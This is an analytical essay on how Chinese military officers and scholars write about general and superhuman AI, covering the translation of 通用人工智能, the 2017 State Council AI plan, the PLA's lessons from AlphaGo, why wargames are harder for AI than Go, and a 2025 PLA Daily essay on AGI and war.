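# Chinese military and academic writing on general and superhuman AI as a source of power

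## What do Chinese writers mean by general and superhuman AI?

Since the mid-2010s, Chinese military officers, defence scientists and university scholars have written about general and superhuman artificial intelligence as a possible weapon and source of national strength, and sometimes as something its makers might fail to control. Some of them teach at the academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, while others run civilian laboratories or advise the government. They share no settled vocabulary. The six-character Chinese phrase that most of them use for "artificial general intelligence" also has a far more ordinary meaning, and much of the Western dispute over whether the Chinese state is seeking such a machine depends on how translators render it.

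### Basic terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of related tasks. Taipei Times (2025) gives the examples of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won at chess, and AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Both far exceeded human ability, but each at one specific task, so "superhuman" means little unless the writer specifies the task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. According to The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025), the phrase caught on in computing in the 2000s as a contrast to narrow AI, and developers still do not agree on exactly what it means. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human minds across nearly all fields.

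Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, are hard to place on this scale. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and they will attempt an answer to almost any question. This makes them general in scope but not necessarily in intelligence, and the Chinese vocabulary does not always distinguish between the two.

| Chinese term | Literal sense | What writers use it for |
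|---|---|---|
| 专用人工智能 | special-purpose AI | Narrow AI |
| 通用人工智能 | general, or general-use, AI | AGI, or merely general-purpose AI |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | An older label for human-level or self-aware AI, often a synonym for AGI |
| 超级智能 | super intelligence | Superintelligence |
| 类脑智能 | brain-like intelligence | AI whose structure or learning rules copy features of the brain ("brain-inspired" in most translations) |
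| 具身智能 | embodied intelligence | AI that learns by perceiving and acting through a robot or a simulated body |

The term "strong AI" can include self-awareness, so a Chinese author who calls strong AI impossible may only be denying that machines will become conscious. That author could still expect machines to outperform people at nearly everything.

### "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"?

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either a machine with general intelligence or AI software that serves many purposes. In English, "general" modifies "intelligence", but in Chinese 通用 (*tongyong*) modifies the whole compound 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence"). 通用 is an everyday word for things in general or common use, and Chinese planners also use it in 高端通用芯片, "high-end general-purpose chips". The two meanings are far apart, since a language model that drafts letters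 and sorts customer complaints is already general-purpose, whether or not it has general intelligence.

The term 通用人工智能 can mean either human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, published an essay on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. The essay introduces the Chinese term and then uses the Latin letters "AGI" throughout, and an editor's note defines the idea as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so the term can only mean AGI there. In an afterword on the same page, Ye Chaoyang described AI as moving from weak to strong and from specialised to 通用人工智能, without the Latin letters. Either translation is defensible in that passage, although the nearby word "strong" favours AGI.

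The third use has had far more readers. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI strategy, the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan). Its list of theoretical research topics includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, meaning data-driven mathematical models and theories of either AGI or general-purpose AI, depending on how one reads 通用人工智能. The surrounding text doesn't settle which is meant. The standard English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), uses "common AI", which English readers are unlikely to connect with human-level machines. Its translators were specialists on Chinese technology policy, so inexperience does not explain the choice.

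Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Beijing puts long-term development goals ahead of pursuing superintelligence. In a June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he warned that 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. Translating every instance as "AGI" would make documents about factory software appear to describe a national AGI programme. He also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

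William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the ambiguity is a distraction. CSET analysts have written most of the Western studies of Chinese AGI research. Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Ben Goertzel, an AGI advocate who spent years in China, popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. They said Goertzel later acknowledged that he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue the initials "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

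Wang's coinage establishes where the term came from, but not what an official drafting industrial policy meant by it years later, and the word order that pleased Goertzel is what allows 通用 to be read as "general-purpose". Usage is better evidence, but it is strongest for the documents that carry the brackets, which translators had no trouble with anyway. CSET's own vocabulary also weakens the argument a little. Its *China's Advanced AI Research* rejects "AGI" as ambiguous and uses "general artificial intelligence" instead. If the English term is ambiguous, then proof that Chinese writers treat the two terms as equivalents only shows that the Chinese term is ambiguous too.

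Both sides seem to be right about different kinds of document. When scientists discuss general AI as a research goal, the CSET reading is the safer default. The State Council's AI policy of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, calls for faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry and part of society through 2035, and "general-purpose" is the sense that fits such a programme. The surrounding words usually show which sense is meant. The abbreviation "AGI" in Latin letters or a comparison with human ability points to artificial general intelligence, while talk of sectors, applications and 赋能 ("empowering" existing industries) points to "general-purpose". Where a text offers neither, as with the single phrase in the 2017 plan, it is best to leave the question open.

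The translation question bears on the larger question of whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence.

### What the 2017 plan contains

The 2017 plan remains the reference point for both camps. General AI appears in it once, while the term 类脑 ("brain-inspired") appears about twenty times.

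The State Council's 2017 plan mentions general AI (通用人工智能) once, under "big data intelligence", in the same entry as understanding language and images and making decisions with incomplete information. Brain-inspired computing has a separate entry, six places further down the list. Whatever the drafters meant by general AI, they grouped it with learning from data, which is closer in spirit to today's language models than to models of the cortex. The plan therefore gives little support to the idea that Chinese officials had already tied general AI to the brain in 2017. It also can't show what they think of LLMs as a route to AGI, since it came out more than five years before ChatGPT.

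The State Council is much more enthusiastic about brain-inspired intelligence. It wants major breakthroughs by 2030 in areas including brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. It also groups brain-inspired intelligence with advanced machine learning and quantum computing as research that might change the whole paradigm of AI. It calls for brain-inspired chips and vision sensors, and for brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning and 智能增长 ("intelligence growth"). A system with those two abilities sounds much like general AI under another name.

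This interest in the brain was not new in 2017. The earlier "Internet Plus" plan, which CSET translated as *Internet Artificial Intelligence Three Year Action and Implementation Plan*, had already named the field. Project funding followed. The 2020 call for proposals under the 2017 plan, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists neural networks modelled on the brain's structure and function first among its basic theory topics. It describes existing networks as needing too many labelled examples, adapting poorly, being hard to explain and wasting energy. Applicants had to build a model of at least a million neurons with abilities such as learning and memory, and to cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude. These are demanding targets for a research project, but they fall well short of a commitment to build a general intelligence.

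A keyword search of the plan for human-level or superhuman AI would mislead. The plan calls for intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" the human level, but the phrase describes "hybrid augmented intelligence", which includes systems with a person in the loop. It also calls for "superhuman" performance from sensors. The characters for superintelligence, 超级智能, appear in the phrase 超级智能计算, which refers to very large computing facilities for AI. DigiChina translates 类脑智能 as "human-like intelligence" at its first appearance and as "brain-inspired intelligence" afterwards, so a reader of the English alone might take the first for a claim about human-level AI.

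Even the plan's most famous goal is ambiguous. In the English version, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and 世界主要人工智能创新中心 could also mean "a major world centre for AI innovation", a less alarming goal.

The drafters call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and tell regulators to watch its effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Their closest reference to AI escaping human control is a call for international research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation", which they do not define. Under the heading of military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry, they want AI to support command decisions, simulated military exercises and defence equipment. They do not mention general AI there.

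### Intelligentized warfare and the battlefield singularity

The plan uses 智能化, "intelligentization", for farms, courts and factories, and PLA writers apply the same word to combat. They use "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) to mean war in which AI has the role that information networks had before, and they place it after two earlier stages of modernisation, mechanization and informatization. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces how the National Defense University presented it as the dominant pattern of future conflict in the 2020 edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*.

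That definition does not require AGI. Target recognition, drone swarms and software that helps military staff plan faster would meet it. Mayer suggests that Chinese writers treat AGI as a natural extension of intelligentization, but he quotes no passage on AGI from the textbook and bases the claim on one 2024 Chinese article about AI in the military.

In some PLA writing, the "battlefield singularity" is the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. The name echoes the "technological singularity" of Western futurists, in which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. The similarity can mislead, because narrow systems could bring about a battlefield singularity merely by reacting faster than people do. An officer who predicts one may have no view on whether machines will ever match human intelligence.

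### Who writes, and what their texts can show

Three military institutions supply most of the PLA authors. The National Defense University, directly under the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the armed forces), educates the most senior commanders, and its professors write about strategy and command. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main centre for military theory, but it has also moved into technology, and in early 2018 it brought in more than 120 researchers from across the services. The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and builds systems. Liu Zhong, a researcher there, was making what a 2015 headline in People's Daily, the party newspaper, called an "external brain" for command and control.

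The main public forum for these writers is PLA Daily, especially its Military Forum page, whose column on intelligentized warfare had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Editors check every piece for agreement with military and party positions, so publication shows that they considered an essay's argument acceptable and worth an officer's time. It does not show that the Central Military Commission has adopted the argument, and a single essay on AGI in such a long series is weak evidence of an institutional view. Foreign readers should also discount some habits of the genre, such as frequent calls to seize the initiative.

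Textbooks carry more weight because they record what an institution teaches, but they are not doctrine. The PLA's nearest equivalent to doctrine is its operational regulations, which it does not usually publish. Many Western specialists rank the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* from the Academy of Military Sciences above the National Defense University's later editions.

Technical papers by military engineers are better evidence of capability than other writing is, but they seldom explain what the engineers think AI will become. A paper on a planning tool can show what a laboratory tried, on what data and with what result, though the prototype may never reach a unit.

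Civilian scientists write for several audiences. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 under the direction of Zhu Songchun, has the disputed term in its Chinese name, where it means AGI. University and state laboratories publish in peer-reviewed journals. *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), for example, reviews the field for other specialists. The computer scientist Huang Tiejun is one of its co-authors. Reviews of this kind are good evidence of which technical routes scientists trust, although scientists who depend on grants from the field they describe may be biased in its favor.

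Scientists also address political leaders directly. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) is a lecture by a computer-vision researcher to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, on AI's development and its effects on society. It is strong evidence of what officials heard, but not of what they concluded from it.

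Scholars of international relations at universities such as Tsinghua, Fudan and Renmin study how AI might shift power between states. They give the fullest arguments about national strength and are freer than military officers to consider speculative cases. Most work from published material, much of it American, so they can reveal little about military programmes that is new to foreign readers.

Some authors belong to more than one of these groups. Hu Xiaofeng, co-author of the AGI essay, was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. His essay has no more official authority than any other newspaper essay, but readers can compare it with his decades of work on military software.

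## What did PLA thinkers conclude from AlphaGo?

The PLA's interest in machines that could plan battles owes a good deal to AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo played Go, an old Chinese game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's top player, in May 2017. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that the PLA, which usually draws lessons from other countries' wars, had this time drawn one from a game. Some PLA writers saw the wins as evidence that a machine could devise better plans than a human commander. How well AlphaGo supports that conclusion depends on how it worked and on how closely Go resembles war.

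### How AlphaGo played

Deep Blue won at chess largely by calculating huge numbers of possible continuations. Go has too many possible positions for that approach. *From Chess to Warfighting* (Pei-Shiue Hsieh, 2021) puts the number at about 10¹⁷¹, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for chess. DeepMind instead trained two neural networks and used them to guide a search.

The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between skilled players, until it could predict the next move 57 percent of the time. The previous record was 44 percent, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*. The network then improved by playing thousands of games against other versions of itself and adjusting towards the moves that won. The value network takes a position and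 returns a single number estimating who will win. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, explained that the policy network reduces the number of moves to examine, while the value network lets the program stop partway through a line of play and judge who is ahead.

Tree search combines the policy and value networks. The program builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, it starts at the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier passes through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries early the moves that an expert would consider, but the bonus shrinks with each visit and *Q* increasingly determines the choice. When the search reaches a new position,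 the program scores it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast game played out to the end, then uses that score to update every *Q* along the path. After many thousands of passes, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Before his match, Lee said he was confident he could win, "at least this time", according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). He lost 4–1. The computer scientist Tian Yuandong wrote in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) that many people had expected computers to need another ten to thirty years to catch up with professionals. An upgraded version called Master then won sixty online games in a row, beating Ke among others. Weeks before Ke's formal match, *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), in the Chinese science journal 科技导报, said the public seemed to expect AlphaGo to win. It won all three games. Chinese censors had forbidden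 websites to stream them live, which Kania thought might reflect official sensitivity about Google.

DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. Hsieh reports that it won every game against the version that had beaten Lee, and about 90 percent of its games against Master. This made the lesson more striking for anyone who saw Go as a model of war, because the strongest player had not learned from humans.

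### From the board to the command post

Lee's defeat led the PLA to hold high-level seminars and symposiums, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Influential PLA strategists saw the match as a turning point because they thought AlphaGo's analysis and strategy were comparable to what war requires. One commentary Kania quotes said that "the board may be likened to the battlefield", the player to the commander and the game to the art of war. In *Learning Without Fighting* (China Brief, 2019), Kania wrote that Chinese strategists had learned that an AI could create tactics and stratagems superior to a human player's in a game that can be compared to a wargame.

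The argument depends mostly on the comparison between planning a battle and playing Go. AlphaGo beat the best human players, and Ke Jie said that some of its moves would never occur in a game between people. If the two are the same sort of problem, a machine with enough practice should be able to out-plan a general, but otherwise Lee Sedol's defeat is weak evidence about generals.

AI support for command decisions also appealed to the PLA for reasons that had little to do with Go. China has not been at war since its 1979 conflict with Vietnam, and China Brief describes command decision-making as one of the PLA's current weaknesses. PLA researchers had already studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s that tried to predict how a battle would unfold and offer the commander options. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming had promoted big data and cloud computing as a way to overcome the "fog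 of war". The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" in planning and decision support. Kania suggested that AI might attract senior officers who distrust their subordinates' judgement, but that the same reluctance to delegate could make them unwilling to hand decisions to a machine.

Other Chinese commentators drew broader lessons. Days after Ke's defeat, Zhu Qichao, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, predicted in *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017) that AI would make wars "more precise, quicker and crueler". His prediction concerned how wars would be fought, not who would direct them. *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution*, an opinion essay published by Sixth Tone in the same weeks, began with Ke's second loss and then raised the question of how to deal with security problems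 that misuse of AI could cause.

Kania also found PLA writers who warned that AI is not "all powerful" and that the military should choose applications to meet operational needs. She saw no official PLA strategy for AI at that point and expected technical and operational officers to disagree. Her evidence therefore supports the claim that several influential writers drew the inference in public, at a time of great excitement about AI, but not that the PLA as a whole did.

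The PLA writers' inference didn't depend on general AI. AlphaGo was a narrow system, as Kania pointed out, and they expected related techniques to surpass people at command, which officers regard as the height of their profession. By contrast, Hsieh, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, thought that only AGI or strong AI could grasp the whole situation on a battlefield in real time and advise a commander on it, and no such system existed in 2021. If Hsieh is right, AlphaGo was a possible starting point for a machine commander but could not show that one was near.

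### How far did Hu Xiaofeng agree?

Hu had joined the National Defense University in 1997, according to War on the Rocks' *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming*, and he led its work on computer wargames. A wargame represents a battle with a map, units, a scenario and rules for deciding the result of each clash, and officers use it to train and try out plans. For Hu, AlphaGo therefore raised the practical question of whether its methods could work in his own software.

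*AlphaGo's breakthrough and challenges of wargaming*, a late 2017 paper by Hu, He Xiaoyuan and Tao Jiuyang, argued that AlphaGo's techniques created new opportunities for wargaming, but that the main difficulty was simulating intelligent human behaviour. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) summarise the argument in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, a review of the field. The 2017 paper described five changes a simulation had to achieve: from false to true, coarse to fine, dead to live, static to moving, and nothing to something. These came down to two abilities, understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next. Machine understanding of the situation was the bottleneck that wargaming had to overcome first, and what a machine needed to understand varied with the level of command.

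Hu's view is much more reserved than the commentary that compared the board to the battlefield. A Go program sees the whole situation as 361 points, each empty, black or white, and its only difficulty is choosing a move. For Hu, much of the difficulty in war is working out what is happening before choosing what to do. In 2020 he and Qi Dawei published an article whose title asks how far game-playing is from operational command. He considered AlphaGo's method worth pursuing but did not treat it as proof that machine command was close. The essay on AGI he co-wrote in 2025 is more ambitious.

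### Why a wargame is harder than Go

Yin Qiyue and his co-authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian laboratory that builds programs to play wargames. Their review compares wargames with the games that AI had already mastered or nearly mastered, as James Goodman and colleagues had recently done outside China in *AI and Wargaming* (2020). The table gives the main differences listed in Yin's review.

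| Source of difficulty | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long chains of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No strategy that beats all others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Heavy chance and high risk | No | No | No | Yes |

A Go player makes about 150 decisions in a game, while a player of StarCraft or a wargame makes thousands. In most of these games, strategies also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that learns to defeat its latest opponent may get worse at defeating earlier ones.

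Hidden information undermines the value network itself. Suppose a commander has one reserve battalion and knows that the enemy's main force is in one of two valleys, but not which one. The chances given below of holding the line are invented for illustration.

| Where the reserve goes | Enemy in the north | Enemy in the south | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 20% | 55% |
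| South | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Between the valleys | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A value network like AlphaGo's estimates the chance of winning from a complete board. If the board shows the enemy in the north, the correct estimate is 90 percent, because the commander will send the reserve north. If it shows the enemy in the south, the correct estimate is also 90 percent. The average is therefore 90 percent, but a commander who can't see the enemy can do no better than 65 percent. The higher figure assumes he knows where the enemy is. His best move is to wait between the valleys, but a search of each board separately would never choose that move, because on either complete board going to the correct valley is better.

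The program also can't attach 65 percent to the visible map. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is in the north. Sending the reserve north succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.7*p*, which is better than waiting once *p* exceeds about 0.64. If scouts report movement and the commander raises *p* to 0.8, the estimated chance of success in the north rises to 76 percent. However, an enemy who knows how the commander reacts to such reports can stage the movement and attack from the south, where the chance of holding is then 20 percent. The value of the position therefore depends on the commander's beliefs and the enemy's habits, including how it deceives, so one number for each board can't represent it.

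Machines can still win games with hidden information. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at two-player poker by computing a strategy that accounts for the different hands an opponent might hold. Yin and colleagues saw poker and StarCraft as evidence that the basic techniques exist for handling the difficulties those games share with wargames. They were more concerned about unequal sides and the large role of chance, and they knew of no published work that had solved either problem in wargames.

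StarCraft's three factions use different units, but its designers keep them roughly equal in strength. In some wargame scenarios, the red side is weaker but has better reconnaissance, while the blue side has more tanks. Self-play usually trains both players in the same way so that each pushes the other to improve, but this can fail when one side starts with a large disadvantage. Wargames also use dice, so a single attack may destroy a squad or do nothing, and lost units never return. Because the same decision can lead to very different results, it is hard for a learning program to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

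Rules and records are also a problem. Hsieh points out that the rules of Go do not change, whereas wargame designers have to keep revising theirs as weapons and tactics develop. DeepMind also had 30 million expert moves to learn from, while wars leave few records in a form that a program can use, and the PLA's own combat experience is decades old. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but that was because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, so every game it played against itself was a real game of Go. The rules of a wargame are only estimates of how troops and weapons perform. A program that plays millions of wargames against itself will become very good at exploiting those estimates, including the mistaken ones. In 2019 China Brief similarly asked whether the PLA might overestimate how well the lessons of its wargames apply to real war.

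### Human-machine wargames

Chinese institutions started holding human-machine matches within months of Ke's defeat. In September 2017 the National Defense University's Joint Operations Academy hosted the first national forum on AI and wargaming. The Institute of Automation's program Prophet 1.0 (先知) beat human teams there seven to one without human help, according to China Brief. In December it beat top teams three to one. In April 2018 an "AI commander" named Xiao Yi beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two in a contest organised by the Chinese Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology.

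These series were so short that an evenly matched machine would still win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. Prophet's first result, seven wins to one, is harder to explain by luck, since an evenly matched machine would do that well only about one time in 28. But the early contests used fairly simple land battles, and the organisers left naval, air and cyber scenarios for later.

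The scores are also weak evidence that AlphaGo's methods suit war. When Yin and colleagues wrote their review, most programs in Chinese wargame contests were "knowledge-driven", meaning that programmers studied how experienced people play and turned their methods into rules. Some could match professional players in particular scenarios. But because these programs copy people instead of learning for themselves, their skill depends on the skill of those people, and their victories don't show that a machine can invent better plans than a commander.

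DeepMind provided a stronger example in 2019 with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. DeepMind first trained it on records of human games, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 95 percent of the time. AlphaStar then improved by self-play. To keep it from forgetting how to beat older strategies, DeepMind had it play in a league against its earlier versions and other programs designed to find weaknesses. AlphaStar reached the rank of Grandmaster, above 99.8 percent of active players on the European server, although Hsieh notes that it had not faced the very best players.

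According to Hsieh, AlphaGo and AlphaStar led China to make AI for computer wargames a development priority. The timing only partly supports this, because the national wargame contest and Prophet both date from 2017, two years before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster. AlphaStar seems to have mattered more as a model for engineers. Yin and colleagues describe its league as a leading method for training wargame programs and propose wargames as a possible next challenge for AI after StarCraft. They also point out that it needed a lot of computing power, including 50,400 CPUs in addition to Google's specialised AI chips, and they doubt that the league would work without changes when the two sides are unequal.

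The Institute of Automation's own program, AlphaWar, learned from human games and self-play. According to Yin and colleagues, who work at the same institute, it passed a Turing test against professional players in 2020. Passing such a test usually means that people could not reliably tell the program's play from a human's, not that it beat them. Other Chinese teams tested learning programs on much smaller battles, such as an even fight between two tanks.

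Wider military use came slowly. China Central Television's Tian Ruonan reported on a demonstration in Henan province at which 20 PLA units and academies showed their wargames. The final of the ninth national wargaming contest had taken place earlier that month, and the contest has been held annually since 2017, so the report dates from 2025. That was the first year in which the armed forces had run large-scale wargaming trials. Officers at the demonstration were still moving units with a mouse, eight years after Prophet's first victory.

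Some observers in Taiwan think the PLA has made more progress than that. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張志威 warns that Prophet and another system, 戰顱 ("War Skull"), can infer the parts of a battlefield that they cannot see. That ability would address the problem of the two valleys and threaten Taiwan's plan to preserve its forces by hiding them. But 張 also recommends that the navy respond with decoys and false data, which could work only if the systems can still be deceived about hidden forces.

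## Do PLA authors expect general AI to change war in kind?

In 2017 Hu Xiaofeng thought that a machine's main weakness as a commander was its poor understanding of the battlefield. In January 2025 he and Rong Ming published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考) in PLA Daily. The essay considers machines that might one day surpass people altogether, and it is the fullest discussion of general AI and war that foreign readers have found in the PLA's press.

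PLA writing commonly distinguishes the form of war (战争形态) from its essence (本质), and whether PLA authors expect a change "in kind" depends on which of the two is meant. Zhang Long (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the navy's newspaper, defined the form of war as its overall state in a given historical stage. Mechanized war was one form and informatized war another. The essence is whatever makes all of them war. An officer can therefore predict an enormous upheaval in the form of war while insisting that war itself has not changed.

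### More than an enabling technology

Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu is much better known. He has written more than ten books, Xi Jinping signed the order for one of his military merit citations, and by 2020 officers and soldiers had played his audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times. The essay took up a full page of the newspaper, and Xinhua carried it online.

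The first question is whether AGI is merely an "enabling" (赋能) technology, a term used often in industrial policy. Rong and Hu began with the sceptics' case that large models can make existing weapons smarter and staff work quicker but cannot bring about a true military revolution. The sceptics add that the models may disappoint, as cyber weapons did after the first excitement. Rong and Hu answered that AGI is "entirely different". It would react faster and know more than any human, and it would make autonomous weapons so quick and numerous that attack became easier than defence. More importantly, they wrote, it would speed up scientific and technological progress.

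They gave that last argument only one sentence, but it is the best argument in the essay. Suppose two armies have equal equipment and both improve it by 5 percent a year. An enabling technology that gives one army a single gain of 20 percent leaves it 20 percent ahead. A technology that speeds up research could instead double that army's rate of improvement to 10 percent a year, so its lead would keep growing.

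| Years | Lead from a single 20% gain | Lead if the rate doubles | Lead if the rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 59% | 27% |
| 20 | 20% | 154% | 60% |

The last column accounts for work that faster research doesn't shorten. If research takes a share *s* of the time needed to develop a weapon, and AGI does that research *k* times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Where research takes a third of the time, even instant research would make the programme only one and a half times as fast, because engineers must still build prototypes, test them and set up factories. Rong and Hu didn't discuss this limit. Their argument still holds, since the lead still grows, but the revolution would arrive much more slowly than the word suggests.

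Rong and Hu's argument has a second problem, which is harder to fix. To show that AI already does more than "enable", they list current uses such as intelligence analysis, training and logistics, but narrow systems can handle all of these. They also write that AGI is developing rapidly, and later call large language models a representative form of it. Large models were what the sceptics were complaining about. If AGI means something beyond those models, the list of current uses is no evidence for it, and if it means the models themselves, Rong and Hu have mostly asserted that the sceptics are wrong.

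### Would general AI end war?

Rong and Hu firmly rejected the idea that AGI would end war. They started from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. On this view, if AGI gave both sides accurate estimates, the weaker side would concede without a fight. Rong and Hu accepted that AGI could prevent many misjudgements, but argued that some wars have other causes. They also argued that AGI would bring new uncertainties, because people cannot fully predict or explain its behaviour and have no experience of using it in war. They called this an "artificial intelligence fog", after the fog of war.

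Better predictions could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble. And if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, so a government that fears attack has a reason to attack even if it would prefer peace and has judged its enemy's strength correctly. This reply is stronger than the first two because it doesn't depend on AGI making mistakes. Blainey's mechanism works when both sides can see who would win, but if striking first gives a large advantage, the winner may be whoever moves first.

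The hopeful view has another problem, which Rong and Hu do not mention. An accurate forecast prevents a war only if both governments believe it. Each would presumably consult its own AI system, trained on its own secrets, and neither could show the other how its system reached an estimate without revealing those secrets.

Their last reason for expecting more conflict was that AGI would spread easily. They said it is easier to use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology, so states that lag behind might field immature AGI weapons. As evidence, they cited the rush by small and medium-sized countries to buy drones after recent wars. But cheap drones spread because they are simple to make and operate, which doesn't show that a system as intelligent as a person would spread the same way. Still, a finished AI model is easy to copy, so AGI may spread easily to countries that can steal or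 buy one.

### What Rong, Hu and Zhang think will stay the same

The essay is much less definite about the nature of war. Rong and Hu wondered whether a fight between autonomous machines would still be "violent and bloody", whether a hopelessly weaker side would get any chance to act, and whether wargame simulations might settle a war before it began. They relied heavily on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that language shapes all human behaviour and that computers could therefore get people to pull the trigger for them. An enemy could use AI to forge evidence and wear down a population's will to fight. They asked whether force would still belong in the definition of war if that worked.

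Rong and Hu concluded that the form of war may change but its essence remains. In their view, war would still compel the enemy to submit, with "collateral damage", whether or not it was bloody. The editor's note at the top of the page says that technology has never changed war's violent nature or its coercive purpose, but by the end Rong and Hu were defending only the coercive purpose. Governments also coerce each other with sanctions and blackmail, so if war is defined without violence, it is hard to say what would count as the loss of its essence.

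Zhang Long expected AI to transform the form of war almost completely but not its essence, which he wrote is "still the politics of bloodshed" in the intelligent age. He predicted leaner organisations, swarms of unmanned weapons and fighting across every domain, and he thought AI would "completely change" the model in which people control and decide. But states would still fight for political ends, some wars would still be just and others unjust, and soldiers and ordinary people would still decide who won. He told his readers, who were naval personnel, to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything.

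The two positions sound alike but rest on different grounds. Rong and Hu located the essence of war in "human nature", which they said comes from culture, history, behaviour and values and would be very difficult for AI to reproduce. The claim about difficulty depends on the state of technology, so progress could overturn it. Zhang's claim is about who goes to war and why, so it would hold even if a machine equalled people in every ability, as long as governments still gave the orders. He would have to reconsider only if AI began to pursue aims of its own. Rong and Hu asked whether people might be unable to control a superior machine, but they left the question open and called for AI to remain under human control.

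Zhang's confidence also has a political source. Party doctrine holds that the masses decide wars and that just causes prevail, and an officer writing in an official newspaper was unlikely to say that algorithms had made it obsolete. His article is good evidence of what the navy wants its sailors to think about AI, but it is weaker as a forecast because he would probably have reached the same conclusion about any new weapon.

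### Can a machine learn war?

Rong and Hu's last question was whether AGI would overturn the theory of war. People had already fed classic military texts and works of philosophy, history and economics into large language models, and found that the models could survey every school of thought and produce views "not without originality". Rong and Hu accepted that this might improve theory, but wrote that the science of war is also practical and that AGI cannot handle the practical side.

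Their flattest denial is that AGI can learn the practice of war, and they barely defended it. The editor's note puts AGI on a par with human intelligence, so the obstacle must be something other than intelligence, most obviously experience. A model that has read every account of a retreat has never had to organise one, but after decades of peace, neither have most PLA officers. The officers learn from exercises, history and wargames, all of which a machine can use to some extent.

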